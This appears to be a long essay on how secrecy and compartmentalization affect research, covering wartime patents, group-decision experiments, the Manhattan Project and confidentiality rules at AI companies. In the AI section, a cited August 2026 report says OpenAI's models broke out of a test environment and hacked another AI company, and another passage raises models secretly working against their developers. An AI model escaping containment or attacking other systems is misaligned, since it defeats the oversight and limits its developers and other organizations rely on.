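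One especially convincing check concerns orders that lasted less than a year. These had no effect, as expected, because patents at the time stayed unpublished for longer than that anyway. If the drop had occurred because secret patents belonged to technical dead ends, it should have appeared with the short orders too. The loss was also concentrated among inventors more than 500 kilometers away, with no clear effect on those closer. That fits the idea that people near an invention hear about it in other ways, while distant ones depend on publication.

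As in Gross's study, the lost citations measure discoveries left unused. They do not measure duplicated effort, although de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite other research that found less duplication when patents became public sooner. They also do not measure errors, because an invention with an undetected fault can be cited like any other. The missing follow-on work may also overstate the loss to invention as a whole, since engineers who never saw a secret radar patent presumably worked on other things, some of them useful. Gross found that the technical fields with the most wartime secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, though he had no good comparison group for judging how they would have grown without the orders.

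The size of the loss seems to depend on who was denied access to the secret. The wartime contractors whose patents Gross found unharmed could ask permission to describe a secret invention to trustworthy firms, especially military suppliers. In the later period, citations from Defense Department contractors fell by about 27 percent of their average, compared with about 72 percent for everyone else. Contractors may have kept inventing simply because the government kept paying them. But the pattern is also consistent with people the government trusted still sharing news of secret inventions, much as American physicists circulated fission results among themselves in 1940 after they had stopped publishing them.

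## When less communication improves a group's results

Patent records show what other inventors did with an idea once it was no longer secret, but little about how secrecy affected the people working on it. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied communication inside groups with small experiments and computer models that let them control who knows what. Much of this work counts against restricting communication, but some of it finds that people solve problems better when they see less of one another's work, at least for a while.

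### Facts that stay out of the discussion

Suppose a committee of three must choose between two designs, A and B. A has six merits and B has four, all equally important. Every member knows all four of B's merits but only two of A's, with no overlap between members. Each member therefore prefers B, but if they pooled what they knew, they would choose A. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

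Stasser and Titus (1985) used a similar example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* to explain why discussion often doesn't solve the problem. People tend to argue for the option they already prefer, and a fact that three people know has three chances to come up. If each member has a one-in-three chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 70 percent of the time, but a fact that only one knows comes up 33 percent. On average the committee would hear 2.8 of B's four merits and two of A's six, so the discussion would seem to confirm everyone's mistaken preference for B.

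Stasser and Titus tested this by having groups of four students choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points, and his rivals had four each. When every student read the complete profiles, 83 percent of 18 groups chose him. In another 38 groups, each student read about only two of his eight good points, though the group together had all eight. Only 18 percent of those groups chose him, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information. In the groups whose information consistently favored one rival, discussion raised that rival's support from 61 to 75 percent. The seven groups of the 38 that chose the best candidate all started with at least two members who preferred him.

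Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split up than when everyone had all of it. The ratio in the 1985 experiment was about four and a half. Meta-analyses often compare odds, and if this one did, the gap in success rates would be less than eightfold but still large.

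Poor discussion is only part of the problem. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people misleading partial information about job candidates, then had them read the record of a discussion that included every fact. Most still didn't choose the right candidate. This suggests that a scientist who has already reached a conclusion from one compartment's evidence may not revise it after seeing the rest.

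Need-to-know rules deliberately create hidden profiles and then restrict the conversations that might resolve them, so a compartmentalized program is worse off than these students, who could at least say whatever they liked. But letting people talk may not help much. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that groups spent more of their discussion on facts everyone knew, while the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that not everyone knew. The Los Alamos colloquia at which speakers asked who could help were probably more useful than a general discussion, because they invited people to offer what the speaker didn't know.

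The problem may be smaller for scientists than in the experiments, since choosing a student president is a matter of judgment. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less when they believe a task has a provable answer, as many technical problems do.

### How a well-connected group can drop the better method

Barriers to communication can help because researchers who share every result can all be misled by the same unlucky one. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* describes four hypothetical medical researchers who know an old treatment well and are considering a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each works on the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only the last two test the new one.

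Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each of these results had a 40 percent chance if the new treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse, so a better treatment would get two such results 16 percent of the time. When all four researchers see both results, their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. Nobody now prefers the new treatment, so nobody tests it again, and further work on the old one can't reveal the mistake. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 56 percent and she would have run another test.

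Zollman simulated many groups of this kind. In some, the researchers formed a circle and each saw only their two neighbors' results. In others, everyone saw all the results. The circles settled on the better method more often but took much longer. When he compared all possible networks of six researchers, four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one would have split the group. If accuracy matters most, he wrote, a group should limit information "without making the network disconnected". A researcher cut off completely might keep using the better method but could never tell the others about it.

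This advantage depends heavily on the numbers in the model. In Zollman's simulations, the old method worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results for a much wider range. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the circle's lead fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent. Even at the original success rates, large groups gained little from the circle. With 100 researchers, the circle found the better method 100 percent of the time and the fully connected group 99.12 percent, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

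Less communication therefore helps in this model only when a few researchers must choose between nearly equal methods on little evidence. Some secret programs probably fit that description, since they have small staffs and can run few tests. But choosing the worse of two nearly equal methods does little damage. A treatment that works 50.1 percent of the time instead of 50 percent helps one more patient in a thousand.

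The result also depends on how often researchers try the option that looks worse. In a related model that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, the fully connected group does better than the circle if researchers do this often enough. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore suggest other ways to keep a group from giving up too early, such as relying on stubborn researchers or requiring more data before anyone rejects a theory. Neddermeyer's small implosion group at Los Alamos was stubborn in this way, and it could continue its work without hiding its results from anyone.

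### Working apart and then comparing

Experiments with people support barriers somewhat better. In Derex and Boyd (2016), *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, 144 students in Montpellier played a computer game in groups of six. They combined ingredients into a remedy for an imaginary virus, and good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths. To get past a certain point, a group needed an advanced ingredient from each path.

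In 12 of the groups, every player could see what the other five had made. None of these groups found both ingredients, because once somebody did well on one path, the others tended to follow. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs. For the first 36 of 72 turns, players saw only their partner's work, and after that they took turns visiting the other pairs. Seven of these groups found both ingredients, and all seven combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead early, but their remedies stopped improving after 35 turns on average.

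Twelve groups of each kind is a small sample, but a difference of seven to none would rarely arise by chance. How closely real research resembles the game is harder to know. Derex and Boyd designed the game so that success on one path made the other unattractive, even though a group eventually needed both. They contrast it with an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, in which better-connected groups did better. Players in that experiment searched a map and could jump from any point to any other, so a group that settled on a poor spot could easily leave it.

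Separation did not always produce variety, either. Five of the groups made up of pairs failed to find both ingredients, and in three of those all the pairs happened to follow the same path. Derex and Boyd warn that outside the laboratory small isolated groups may lose skills, a risk the game did not include. They expect a middle level of contact to be best, and Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) reach the same conclusion in *Divide and conquer*.

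In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied how often people saw one another's work. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, and each player had 17 attempts. Some players saw their partners' latest routes before every new attempt, some before every third attempt, and some never. In a second set of trials, players could also reload their own best route with one click.

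| Contact between players | Groups that found the shortest route | Groups that found it when players could reload their best route |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Every third attempt | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 38.1% |

In the first set, occasional contact beat constant contact by 15 percentage points. The difference between occasional contact and none could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that occasional contact helps a group find the best answer more often than isolation does. But players with occasional contact produced better routes on average than isolated players, and their routes were as good on average as those of players with constant contact. Even a group's leading player often improved after seeing the others' worse routes, apparently by borrowing good sections from them.

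The advantage disappeared when players could reload their best route. They then tried 20 to 29 percent fewer different routes, so they had less variety to share when they saw one another's work. This is a serious limitation, since almost every real research group keeps its best result on file. Breaks from contact may help such a group only if its members are willing to set that result aside and start again.

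### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Separation is also useful for checking work. Suppose a design contains 1,000 errors and each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of the errors get past both, which leaves 10. A third such reviewer would reduce that to one.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot. Both are blind to the same 50 errors. Each also misses 50 of the remaining 950, and by chance both miss about three of those. Together the two reviewers leave about 53 errors, or 5 percent, although each catches as many errors as before. Adding a third reviewer with the same blind spot would still leave those 50.

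In an extreme case, the torpedo station at Newport checked its torpedoes' depth gear with a recorder that had the same flaw. Admiral Lockwood's fishing net was much cruder but gave a far better check because it did not share that flaw. Two reviewers can also miss the same errors if they studied under the same people or use the same computer program, and even rival weapons laboratories can make the same assumptions about physics.

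Keeping reviewers apart prevents the second from simply accepting what the first said, but it doesn't change what either of them knows. Need-to-know rules may even create a shared blind spot if security officers withhold the same fact from both, and the second review then adds little to the first.

### Kurchatov's private answers

The Soviet atomic project used secrecy to get independent checks. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who became its scientific director in 1943, read reports that Soviet spies had obtained on the British and American work. Very few of his colleagues knew about them. In a memorandum of March 7, 1943, he considered whether the British material had been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists. He thought it was genuine, but noted that Soviet laboratories still lacked the equipment to verify much of it.

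As those laboratories grew, Kurchatov could compare their results with the foreign ones. If a Soviet group that had never seen the American figure got the same number, he had more reason to trust both the group and the spies. If the numbers differed, he could ask the group to repeat its work without telling it why. If the physicists had known the American figure, they might have searched for mistakes until their result matched it and then stopped. Blind audits of AI models rely on the same principle, since the investigators don't know what flaw the organizers have planted.

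Kurchatov himself knew the expected answer, which weakened the check. He had more reason to question a result that disagreed with the intelligence than one that agreed, so an error both countries had made could easily have survived. His physicists also used scarce time and materials repeating measurements that others had already made. That was worthwhile when the figure was important and doubtful, but much less so when the spies were right and he had other reasons to believe them.

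The Soviet government kept the intelligence from its scientists mainly to protect its spies, and the independent checks were a side benefit. Nobody knows how many Soviet errors Kurchatov caught this way, so we can't tell from this case how much the method helped. The project also gave up independence when reliability seemed more important. Its first bomb closely followed the American design, which the Americans had already shown would work.

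### What need-to-know rules have in common with the models

Need-to-know rules stop groups from copying one another. A team that doesn't hear about a rival method's early success is less likely to abandon its own, and if two separated teams reach the same answer, their agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is right.

But this helps only if both teams are working on the same question, as everyone is in Zollman's model and the two games. Need-to-know rules usually divide a program by task, so each group holds a different part of the answer, as in a hidden profile. In 1940, Columbia's fission and isotope separation groups were doing different work, so the barrier between them kept facts apart without making either group an independent check on the other.

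The barriers in the models also let results through eventually. Results pass from neighbor to neighbor in Zollman's circle, and the players in both games met or compared routes on a schedule. A need-to-know rule normally has no such schedule and stays in place until someone with authority makes an exception.

Philip Abelson's work on thermal diffusion resembles the Montpellier game in some ways. His Navy team kept developing the method while the Army's project favored others, and it proved useful once the Army combined it with its own methods. But the two projects made contact late, and the Navy's separate budget probably did more than secrecy to keep the work going.

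The players in both games knew their goal and how well they were doing. The barriers hid only other players' attempts. Need-to-know rules may also hide the purpose of the work or the reason for a safety limit, as they did at Oak Ridge. These models and experiments provide no evidence that researchers work better without such information.

The network models also leave out the possibility that barriers drive people away. *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure* describes another deliberately simple model, this one of open science, in which a seemingly small policy change can shrink a community of researchers until it is much less open and less creative.

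A program can get the benefits of separation without secrecy. An open laboratory can have two teams do the same calculation and ask them not to compare notes until both have finished. Its managers can reserve this for results important enough to justify doing the work twice. Security officers place barriers according to what a spy might learn, so any improvement in checking is largely accidental. A secret program can also set up independent checks deliberately, but it needs someone who, like Kurchatov, is allowed to see both answers and has time to compare them.

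## Motivation, recruitment and careers under secrecy

Unlike the students who played those games, people in secret programs often don't know what they are trying to achieve. Two wartime examples suggest opposite answers about how much this matters. At Los Alamos, soldiers who ran calculating machines reportedly worked many times faster after Richard Feynman told them what the numbers were for. At Oak Ridge, young women who did not know what their machines were making reportedly outproduced scientists who did.

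### Feynman's computing group

Los Alamos received a set of IBM punched-card machines in April 1944 and soon used them to simulate implosion. Operators punched numbers onto cards and carried the decks from one machine to the next. Each circuit of the room advanced the simulation by one small time step, and a complete simulation, which the staff called a problem, took many circuits. Most of the operators were enlisted men from the Special Engineer Detachment, and the Army had told them nothing about the work.

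In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalled that the group had finished only three problems in the nine months before he took it over. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for Feynman to give the men a lecture. They learned that they were helping to fight the war and what their results meant, for instance that a higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy. Feynman called the effect a "complete transformation". The men worked at night without supervision, invented better methods and finished nine problems in the next three months, which was nine times their earlier rate.

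Two histories of the computing facility support a smaller increase. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, counts eight problems finished by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, dates the lecture to about March 1945 and counts 12 problems from April to July. Feynman and Archer agree that the group finished about three problems a month after the lecture, but Lewis's count implies that it had been faster before the lecture than Feynman said. If Lewis's count is right, the group became a little over three times as fast.

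Running several problems at once could account for most of that increase in output. At first the group ran one problem at a time, so some machines sat idle while they waited for cards. The soldiers then gave each problem its own color of card and ran two or three together. The group had finished eight problems in nine months when it ran them one after another, which is about 34 days each. It later finished three a month. If three were always in progress, each took about 30 days, which is hardly faster than before. With two in progress, each would have taken about 20 days. Feynman told a colleague who wanted a quick answer that a single problem took much longer than the group's output suggested.

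However, according to both histories, the soldiers came up with the colored cards after the lecture, so the new method may have been one of its effects. They could have noticed idle machines without knowing about the bomb, but the lecture may have given them a reason to care.

Another of their inventions depended more on understanding the calculation, and they would probably not have thought of it if they had seen the cards only as things to punch and sort. Shortly before the Trinity test, the group had about a month to simulate the design that the laboratory would explode, too little time to start again after every mistake. The men noticed that an error affected only neighboring cards at first and spread a little further on each pass through the machines. They reran only about ten cards from around the error. This small deck moved faster than the full deck of fifty, and when it caught up,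 they put the corrected cards back. Feynman had been away for three days after his wife's death, and when he came back and objected to the extra decks, they told him to get out.

Other changes make the size of the lecture's effect uncertain. In November 1944 the group began using new multiplying machines, two of which could also divide. Until then, operators had divided by looking up a reciprocal in a separate deck and multiplying by it. The new machines arrived too early to explain a jump in April, but they affect Feynman's comparison because most of his nine slow months came before them. In January 1945 the laboratory moved Stanley Frankel, the physicist who had set up the system, to another group. According to Feynman, Frankel had stopped supervising and was busy making a machine print arctangent tables the laboratory already had. Replacing him with a supervisor the soldiers liked would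 probably have helped even if the new one had told them nothing. Archer notes that the group finished no problems in March, so some recovery was likely anyway.

A rough comparison group worked one floor above the machines, where about 25 people did calculations with desk calculators. Lewis reports that nobody gave them the same lecture. In the spring of 1944 Feynman had them race the new machines, and they kept up for about two days before they tired. People who had not been told the purpose could evidently work very hard for a short time. But Lewis gives no monthly output for this group, and several of its early members were married to senior scientists, so they may have known or guessed more than the soldiers did.

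### The race at Oak Ridge

The calutrons at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant were vacuum tanks in which magnets separated beams of uranium atoms by weight. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who oversaw the plant, had feared he might need hundreds or even thousands of people with doctorates to run them. Tennessee Eastman, which operated Y-12, instead trained young women, many straight out of high school.

Nichols's recollection is the best available source for the contest between the women operators and Ernest Lawrence's scientists. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025) quotes him as saying that the scientists would run each new unit until they had learned how to operate it, then hand it over to the company. Nichols told Lawrence that the women were outproducing his PhDs. They checked, and he was right. Lawrence said the scientists weren't trying, so Nichols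 told him to make them try, and the women still won. Nichols thought they won because they "were trained like soldiers", while the scientists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations on the dials.

Nichols gave no output figures, and he was not a neutral judge because he had helped to staff the plant. The Tennessee Encyclopedia places the losing scientists at Berkeley instead of Oak Ridge, perhaps because Lawrence's men came from there. The contest probably happened, since Nichols remembered it in some detail, but these accounts don't show how much the women won by.

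The race measured how much uranium the women and the scientists could each process by keeping the machines steady. According to the Department of Energy, the women alerted a supervisor when something went wrong, while the scientists tried to find out why. It made sense for the women to leave the diagnosis to others because the plant employed people to do it. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, a foreman remembered a crew of fifty women with five startup men, plus electricians and others, for 48 calutrons.

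A short race also doesn't measure the value of what an investigation might teach. Suppose a scientist stops one calutron for a day and finds an adjustment that raises the output of all 48 by 1 percent. The crew recovers the lost production in just over two days, and everything after that is a gain. If he finds nothing, the day is wasted. Nichols may well have been right that most of the scientists' investigations wasted time on machines that already worked, but Lawrence's team had needed the same curiosity to get each new unit running.

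The company also gave the women a purpose, though not always the true one. One of its cover stories was that the plant made a gasoline catalyst so that bombers could fly farther. Managers told the operators their work was vital to the war, according to the Department of Energy. The operators also liked the higher pay and the independence, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia. They therefore had much of the motivation that Feynman's lecture gave the soldiers, but not the technical explanation, which they had little use for at the dials.

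### When it helps to know the purpose

The two cases may differ because knowing the purpose helps people who must improvise and matters less to people who only have to keep a process steady. The soldiers gained most from changing how they worked, while the calutron operators did best by following their training. The safety problem at Oak Ridge is an exception, since those workers had routine jobs and still needed an explanation.

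But neither case tests the idea properly. Feynman's men got a new boss, new methods and an explanation within a few months. The calutron teams differed in training, experience and temperament as well as in what they knew. A fair test would require two groups of similar operators, only one of which was told the purpose of the work.

Frankel's behavior also shows that knowing the purpose of the work is not enough to keep people on task, since he knew what the calculations were for and still got distracted by an interesting machine. Lawrence's scientists had a similar problem in the calutron contest, which is probably the best evidence for Groves's claim that compartmentalization made people more efficient. Their interest in their instruments slowed them down. Telling them less about the bomb would not have fixed this, and the women might not have become distracted even if they had known more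 about it.

### Hiring for a job nobody may describe

Secrecy makes it hard to tell a candidate why a job is worth taking. The physicist Robert Wilson broke the rules by telling Feynman, then a graduate student at Princeton, about a secret project to separate uranium. Wilson was sure that Feynman would join once he knew. Feynman refused and went back to his thesis, but after about three minutes he began to worry that Germany might build a bomb, and he started work that afternoon.

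Other people joined Los Alamos without any such explanation. Lewis describes Josephine Powers, who applied by mail for a computing job without knowing the laboratory's name or exact location. Naomi Livesay, a mathematician, accepted a mysterious offer and arrived in February 1944 to find that the group she was to join no longer existed. She happened to be the only person there with formal training on the IBM machines. She programmed them by rewiring their control panels, and the implosion work began about a week after the machines were delivered.

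Livesay's offer came from Joseph Hirschfelder, a chemist who knew her from the University of Wisconsin and had already found her one job. She later recruited a former colleague, Eleanor Ewing, in the same way. When an employer can't describe the work, candidates have to trust the person asking. That can produce excellent hires, but a program that recruits mostly through friends will miss good people its staff have never met. Its staff may also share the same blind spots.

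Recruiting for secret work was easier in wartime. Candidates could guess that a secret government job would help win the war, and many had poor alternatives. Ewing had a tedious teaching job that she could not freely leave because the government considered it essential. Livesay's professors had denied her the usual doctorate because they believed women had no place in mathematics. A peacetime laboratory recruiting a physicist with other good offers has neither advantage.

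### Credit without publication

Scientists usually build their careers on published papers, but a weapons scientist may have ten years of excellent reports that a university hiring committee is not allowed to see. The committee has to rely on references, often from people who can't say much about the work either. This makes it harder for the scientist to leave, which helps the laboratory keep its staff but also gives cautious graduates a good reason not to join.

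The secret conferences and journals that Westwick described were a partial substitute, since scientists could earn a reputation among colleagues with clearances. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at Livermore in the late 1980s, described another in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). Nuclear tests there served as a kind of initiation, and scientists gained standing by taking responsibility for a successful test. When testing ended, younger designers lost that way to prove themselves.

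Gusterson also found that many scientists had chosen Livermore partly to avoid academic life. They expected interesting physics and good equipment without the constant pressure to publish and compete for grants, so the lack of publications was partly a benefit to them. But fieldwork inside a laboratory mostly reaches people who were content to stay, so it can't measure how many others turned down a job or left because they wanted public credit.

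Some of the wartime computing staff at Los Alamos had very successful careers after they left. John Kemeny, a soldier who worked under Feynman, helped invent the programming language BASIC and became president of Dartmouth College. Richard Hamming, who helped keep the machines running, went to Bell Laboratories and devised error-correcting codes. They had learned methods that other employers could use, and after August 1945 the public knew what Los Alamos had done. GCHQ's inventors of public-key encryption, by contrast, waited decades for public credit.

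Secret reports can at least preserve a record of who did the work. Archer compiled a probably incomplete list of the IBM operators, largely from the names on old technical reports. Lewis found much less about the people who calculated by hand. He blames this partly on the first histories, which were written by people mainly interested in machines, so secrecy was not the only reason the hand calculators were forgotten.

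A career in secret work also depends on keeping the approval of security officials. Feynman remembered that Army investigators woke Kemeny in the middle of the night and questioned him under bright lights about his father, whom they suspected of being a communist. Frankel went on to a successful career in computing, but his government work ended in the McCarthy era. Security rules also affected families. Censors removed a shopping list from a letter by Feynman's wife because they took it for a code, and Condon considered his family's life inside the fence when he decided to leave.

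### What people liked about secret work

Many people who worked at Los Alamos remembered it as the best time of their lives. Thorpe and Shapin collected statements that science had never been freer or more fun. Some residents said the fence kept outsiders out rather than residents in. A scientist's wife doubted that she would ever again live in a community with such deep friendship and cooperation. Others praised the lack of class distinctions between famous scientists and beginners.

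Secrecy may have contributed to the residents' happiness, since people who share a secret and live behind the same fence have few others to talk to. But the residents were also young, with an average age of 29 by one calculation, and they shared an urgent goal and almost unlimited funding. People on an unclassified project with the same advantages might have been just as happy.

Staff could be loyal without openness between groups. Lawrence's laboratory was more strictly compartmentalized than Los Alamos, yet Nichols thought it was the most cohesive of all the scientific groups he dealt with and that the others had dissension. He attributed its spirit to Lawrence, whose staff "would just swear by him and would work night and day".

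A young physicist also lost very little by giving up publication during the war. Most research outside the classified programs had stopped, and many of the people whose opinion mattered were working inside them. Feynman arrived at Los Alamos with a new doctorate and no reputation, and the recognition he gained there probably helped him at least as much as a published paper would have. Hans Bethe soon made him a group leader, and Niels Bohr asked to see him privately because he was the one person willing to tell Bohr that an idea was bad.

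### The 1970 warning about recruitment

That advantage had largely disappeared by 1970, when the Pentagon's task force on secrecy warned about recruitment. One member predicted that if the trend continued for another decade, American weapons research would be "little better than mediocre". The task force told the Defense Science Board that the cause was partly growing isolation from scientific peers and limited accountability to them. It also thought academic scientists would find it somewhat easier to help with defense problems if the government classified much less.

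The task force gave no figures on job offers, refusals or the quality of recruits. It was writing during the Vietnam War, when military research was unpopular on many campuses, and it acknowledged the prevailing "environment". A physicist who turned down a weapons laboratory in 1970 might have objected to the war, the weapons or the secrecy, and less classification would have addressed only the objection to secrecy.

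Later events don't bear out the gloomiest prediction, since secret work could evidently still attract some first-rate people. Within the decade, a secret team at Lockheed had flown the first stealth test aircraft, and cryptographers at IBM and the National Security Agency were years ahead of open researchers on at least one important method. These are selected successes from outside the nuclear weapons laboratories, so the average recruit could still have been getting worse.

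Concern about weapons staff returned in 1999, when a commission under Admiral Henry Chiles warned Congress about an aging nuclear weapons workforce and strong competition for technical talent. By then the Cold War was over, nuclear testing had stopped and software companies were hiring aggressively, so the warning is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy on recruitment. Asking candidates why they turned down classified and unclassified jobs with similar pay at the same laboratory would provide better evidence.

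## What AI developers keep confidential, and the effect on safety research

Researchers who join an AI developer now accept some of the same restrictions as weapons scientists. They may need permission to publish, and at some companies they can't discuss a project with a colleague who hasn't been given access to it. The companies make these rules themselves, so they can change them at any time without telling anyone outside. Most of what the public knows about the rules comes from a few press reports that quote unnamed staff.

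### Who can see what

Outsiders can learn more about an AI developer's work than about a weapons laboratory's, because the company sells its models. Anyone can test a released model and publish what they find, but the company usually keeps much of its training process secret. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris writes, for example, that very little is public about how the leading companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He writes that such details could matter for judging whether a model might secretly work against its developers.

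Outsiders also learn about some models late. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. By Shlegeris's count, the company kept o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, secret for ten months. He thinks competition has since shortened these delays. Anthropic held back its Mythos model but published test results a month after its own staff began using it.

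Information is also restricted between rival developers, and noncompete agreements can keep people from carrying knowledge from one to another. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some senior researchers who left had to spend a year on paid leave before joining a competitor. Researchers who change jobs can bring news to their new employer, as Quist's gatekeepers did in open laboratories, but a year's wait makes that news much less useful.

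Governments have only recently begun to require disclosure. A California law, SB-53, makes companies report to the state's emergency services office every three months on risks from models they use internally.

### Tents and compute multipliers

OpenAI restricts what its teams can learn from one another, a practice called "information tenting" that the Financial Times described in July 2025. While OpenAI was developing o1 under the codename Strawberry, only colleagues with access to the project could discuss it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company physically separated parts of its computer systems from outside networks and required fingerprint scans for some laboratories.

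One person told the newspaper, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing". Under such a rule, a researcher who needs a single number must either be told about the whole project or do without the number. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun telling more people about only the parts they needed to know, which is closer to an ordinary need-to-know rule.

OpenAI reportedly tightened its security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tents would do little to prevent distillation, because it requires only the answers. They make more sense as protection against employees who leak or spy. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI said it was not responding to a specific breach, which fits with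 its having already tented o1 in 2024.

By 2023, Anthropic had compartmentalized its "compute multipliers", design improvements that make training more efficient and so act like extra computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that only people who needed to know about a particular multiplier learned of it. Only a few employees could therefore leak all of them, though more could leak one. He argued that a company of 1,000 people who all knew every secret would certainly have a leaker and a spy.

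Compartmentalization works well for this kind of secret. Suppose a company has five multipliers, each of which makes training 1.5 times as efficient. If their effects are independent, all five together make it about 7.6 times as efficient, but an employee who knows one of them can give a rival only the 1.5-fold gain. Amodei also said that some of the secrets amount to a one-line equation, which anyone could memorize.

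He admitted that a state could steal Claude's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it made the theft a top priority. Hiding the multipliers from most staff doesn't help much against such a theft, because a thief can run stolen weights without knowing how the company produced them. He did not estimate how much the compartments slowed his researchers.

These accounts are one to three years old, and the companies have had reasons to change their rules since. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had announced new security protocols after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another AI company. The danger there came from models rather than from staff leaking information, so stricter security need not limit what teams can share with each other. It might even require more sharing, because investigators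 of such an incident need information from everyone who worked on the model, the test and the network. The tents that staff described in 2025 may now be looser or tighter.

### Why results stay unpublished

Fear of theft explains the tents and compartments better than it explains why companies withhold finished papers. Google DeepMind's publication rules have a more obvious commercial motive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company publishing its work on the transformer now. Google introduced that design, the basis of today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, a rival, built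 its first GPT model on it the following year and did much of the extensive work that followed.

A six-month embargo on a company's papers can add up when researchers inside and outside the company build on each other's results. If each side needs six months to respond to the other, a full exchange takes a year without the embargo and 18 months with it.

Some of DeepMind's decisions seem to have had more to do with reputation. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats researchers' claims that the company held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The second is harder to explain, but managers may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing weaknesses in Google's models. At OpenAI, according to a former researcher quoted in Transformer's *The perils of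 AI safety's insularity*, claims about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

Withholding results to protect a company's reputation probably damages the quality of published research more than an embargo does, because the company chooses what to publish based on the findings. Suppose a company tests 100 safety methods and half of them work. If it publishes 90 percent of the successes and 30 percent of the failures, readers see 45 successes and 15 failures and conclude that three-quarters of the methods work. A six-month embargo on all results would make readers wait but would not give them a false success rate.

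Developers also hold back dual-use results, which could help people build dangerous systems as well as safe ones. The AI company Conjecture published its internal policy on such results partly so that outsiders could hold the company to it, while conceding that "secrecy can hurt productivity". The line between safety and capability is often unclear. Amodei told Patel that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle help make models more capable, and that Anthropic might choose not to talk about it in that case. If a company publishes nothing on a subject, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has found nothing or has found something it considers risky to share.

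Many papers probably stay unwritten because writing takes time. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI in 2023, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spare the time to write. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Researchers can avoid that wait by posting papers online, but they still have to write them. Anthropic researchers have said informally that they are generally free to publish safety work and that they weigh its usefulness against the effort. If most unpublished work is held back for this reason, looser confidentiality rules would bring out little of it. Nobody outside the companies has counted how many papers went unpublished for each reason.

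### How much safety research loses

The most specific complaint about publication rules comes from a former OpenAI employee who spoke to Transformer anonymously. He described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances rather than rigor. He said that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. This loss is hard to measure because a project that nobody starts produces no paper to withhold. Gross faced a similar problem in studying firms that stopped patenting after wartime secrecy orders, but he could compare them with other firms.

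He is one witness, and others at the same company had an easier time. Hilton said he had been relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspected that staying insulated had since become harder. Seven current and former scientists spoke to the Financial Times about DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). With that many sources, it is fairly safe to believe that DeepMind's rules became stricter, but this doesn't show what safety research lost as a result.

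There is less evidence that barriers between teams impede safety work. SiliconANGLE and City AM both report that tenting slowed collaboration at OpenAI, but they rely on the same Financial Times article, so they count as one source. Neither names a safety project that suffered. The harm is still plausible. To predict what could go wrong with a model, a safety team needs to know how other teams train it, and if the riskiest projects are in separate tents, it needs someone in each who is willing to help. But as with the Manhattan Project, growth could explain some of the slowdown, since the freer conversations that staff remember may have been possible partly because the company was smaller.

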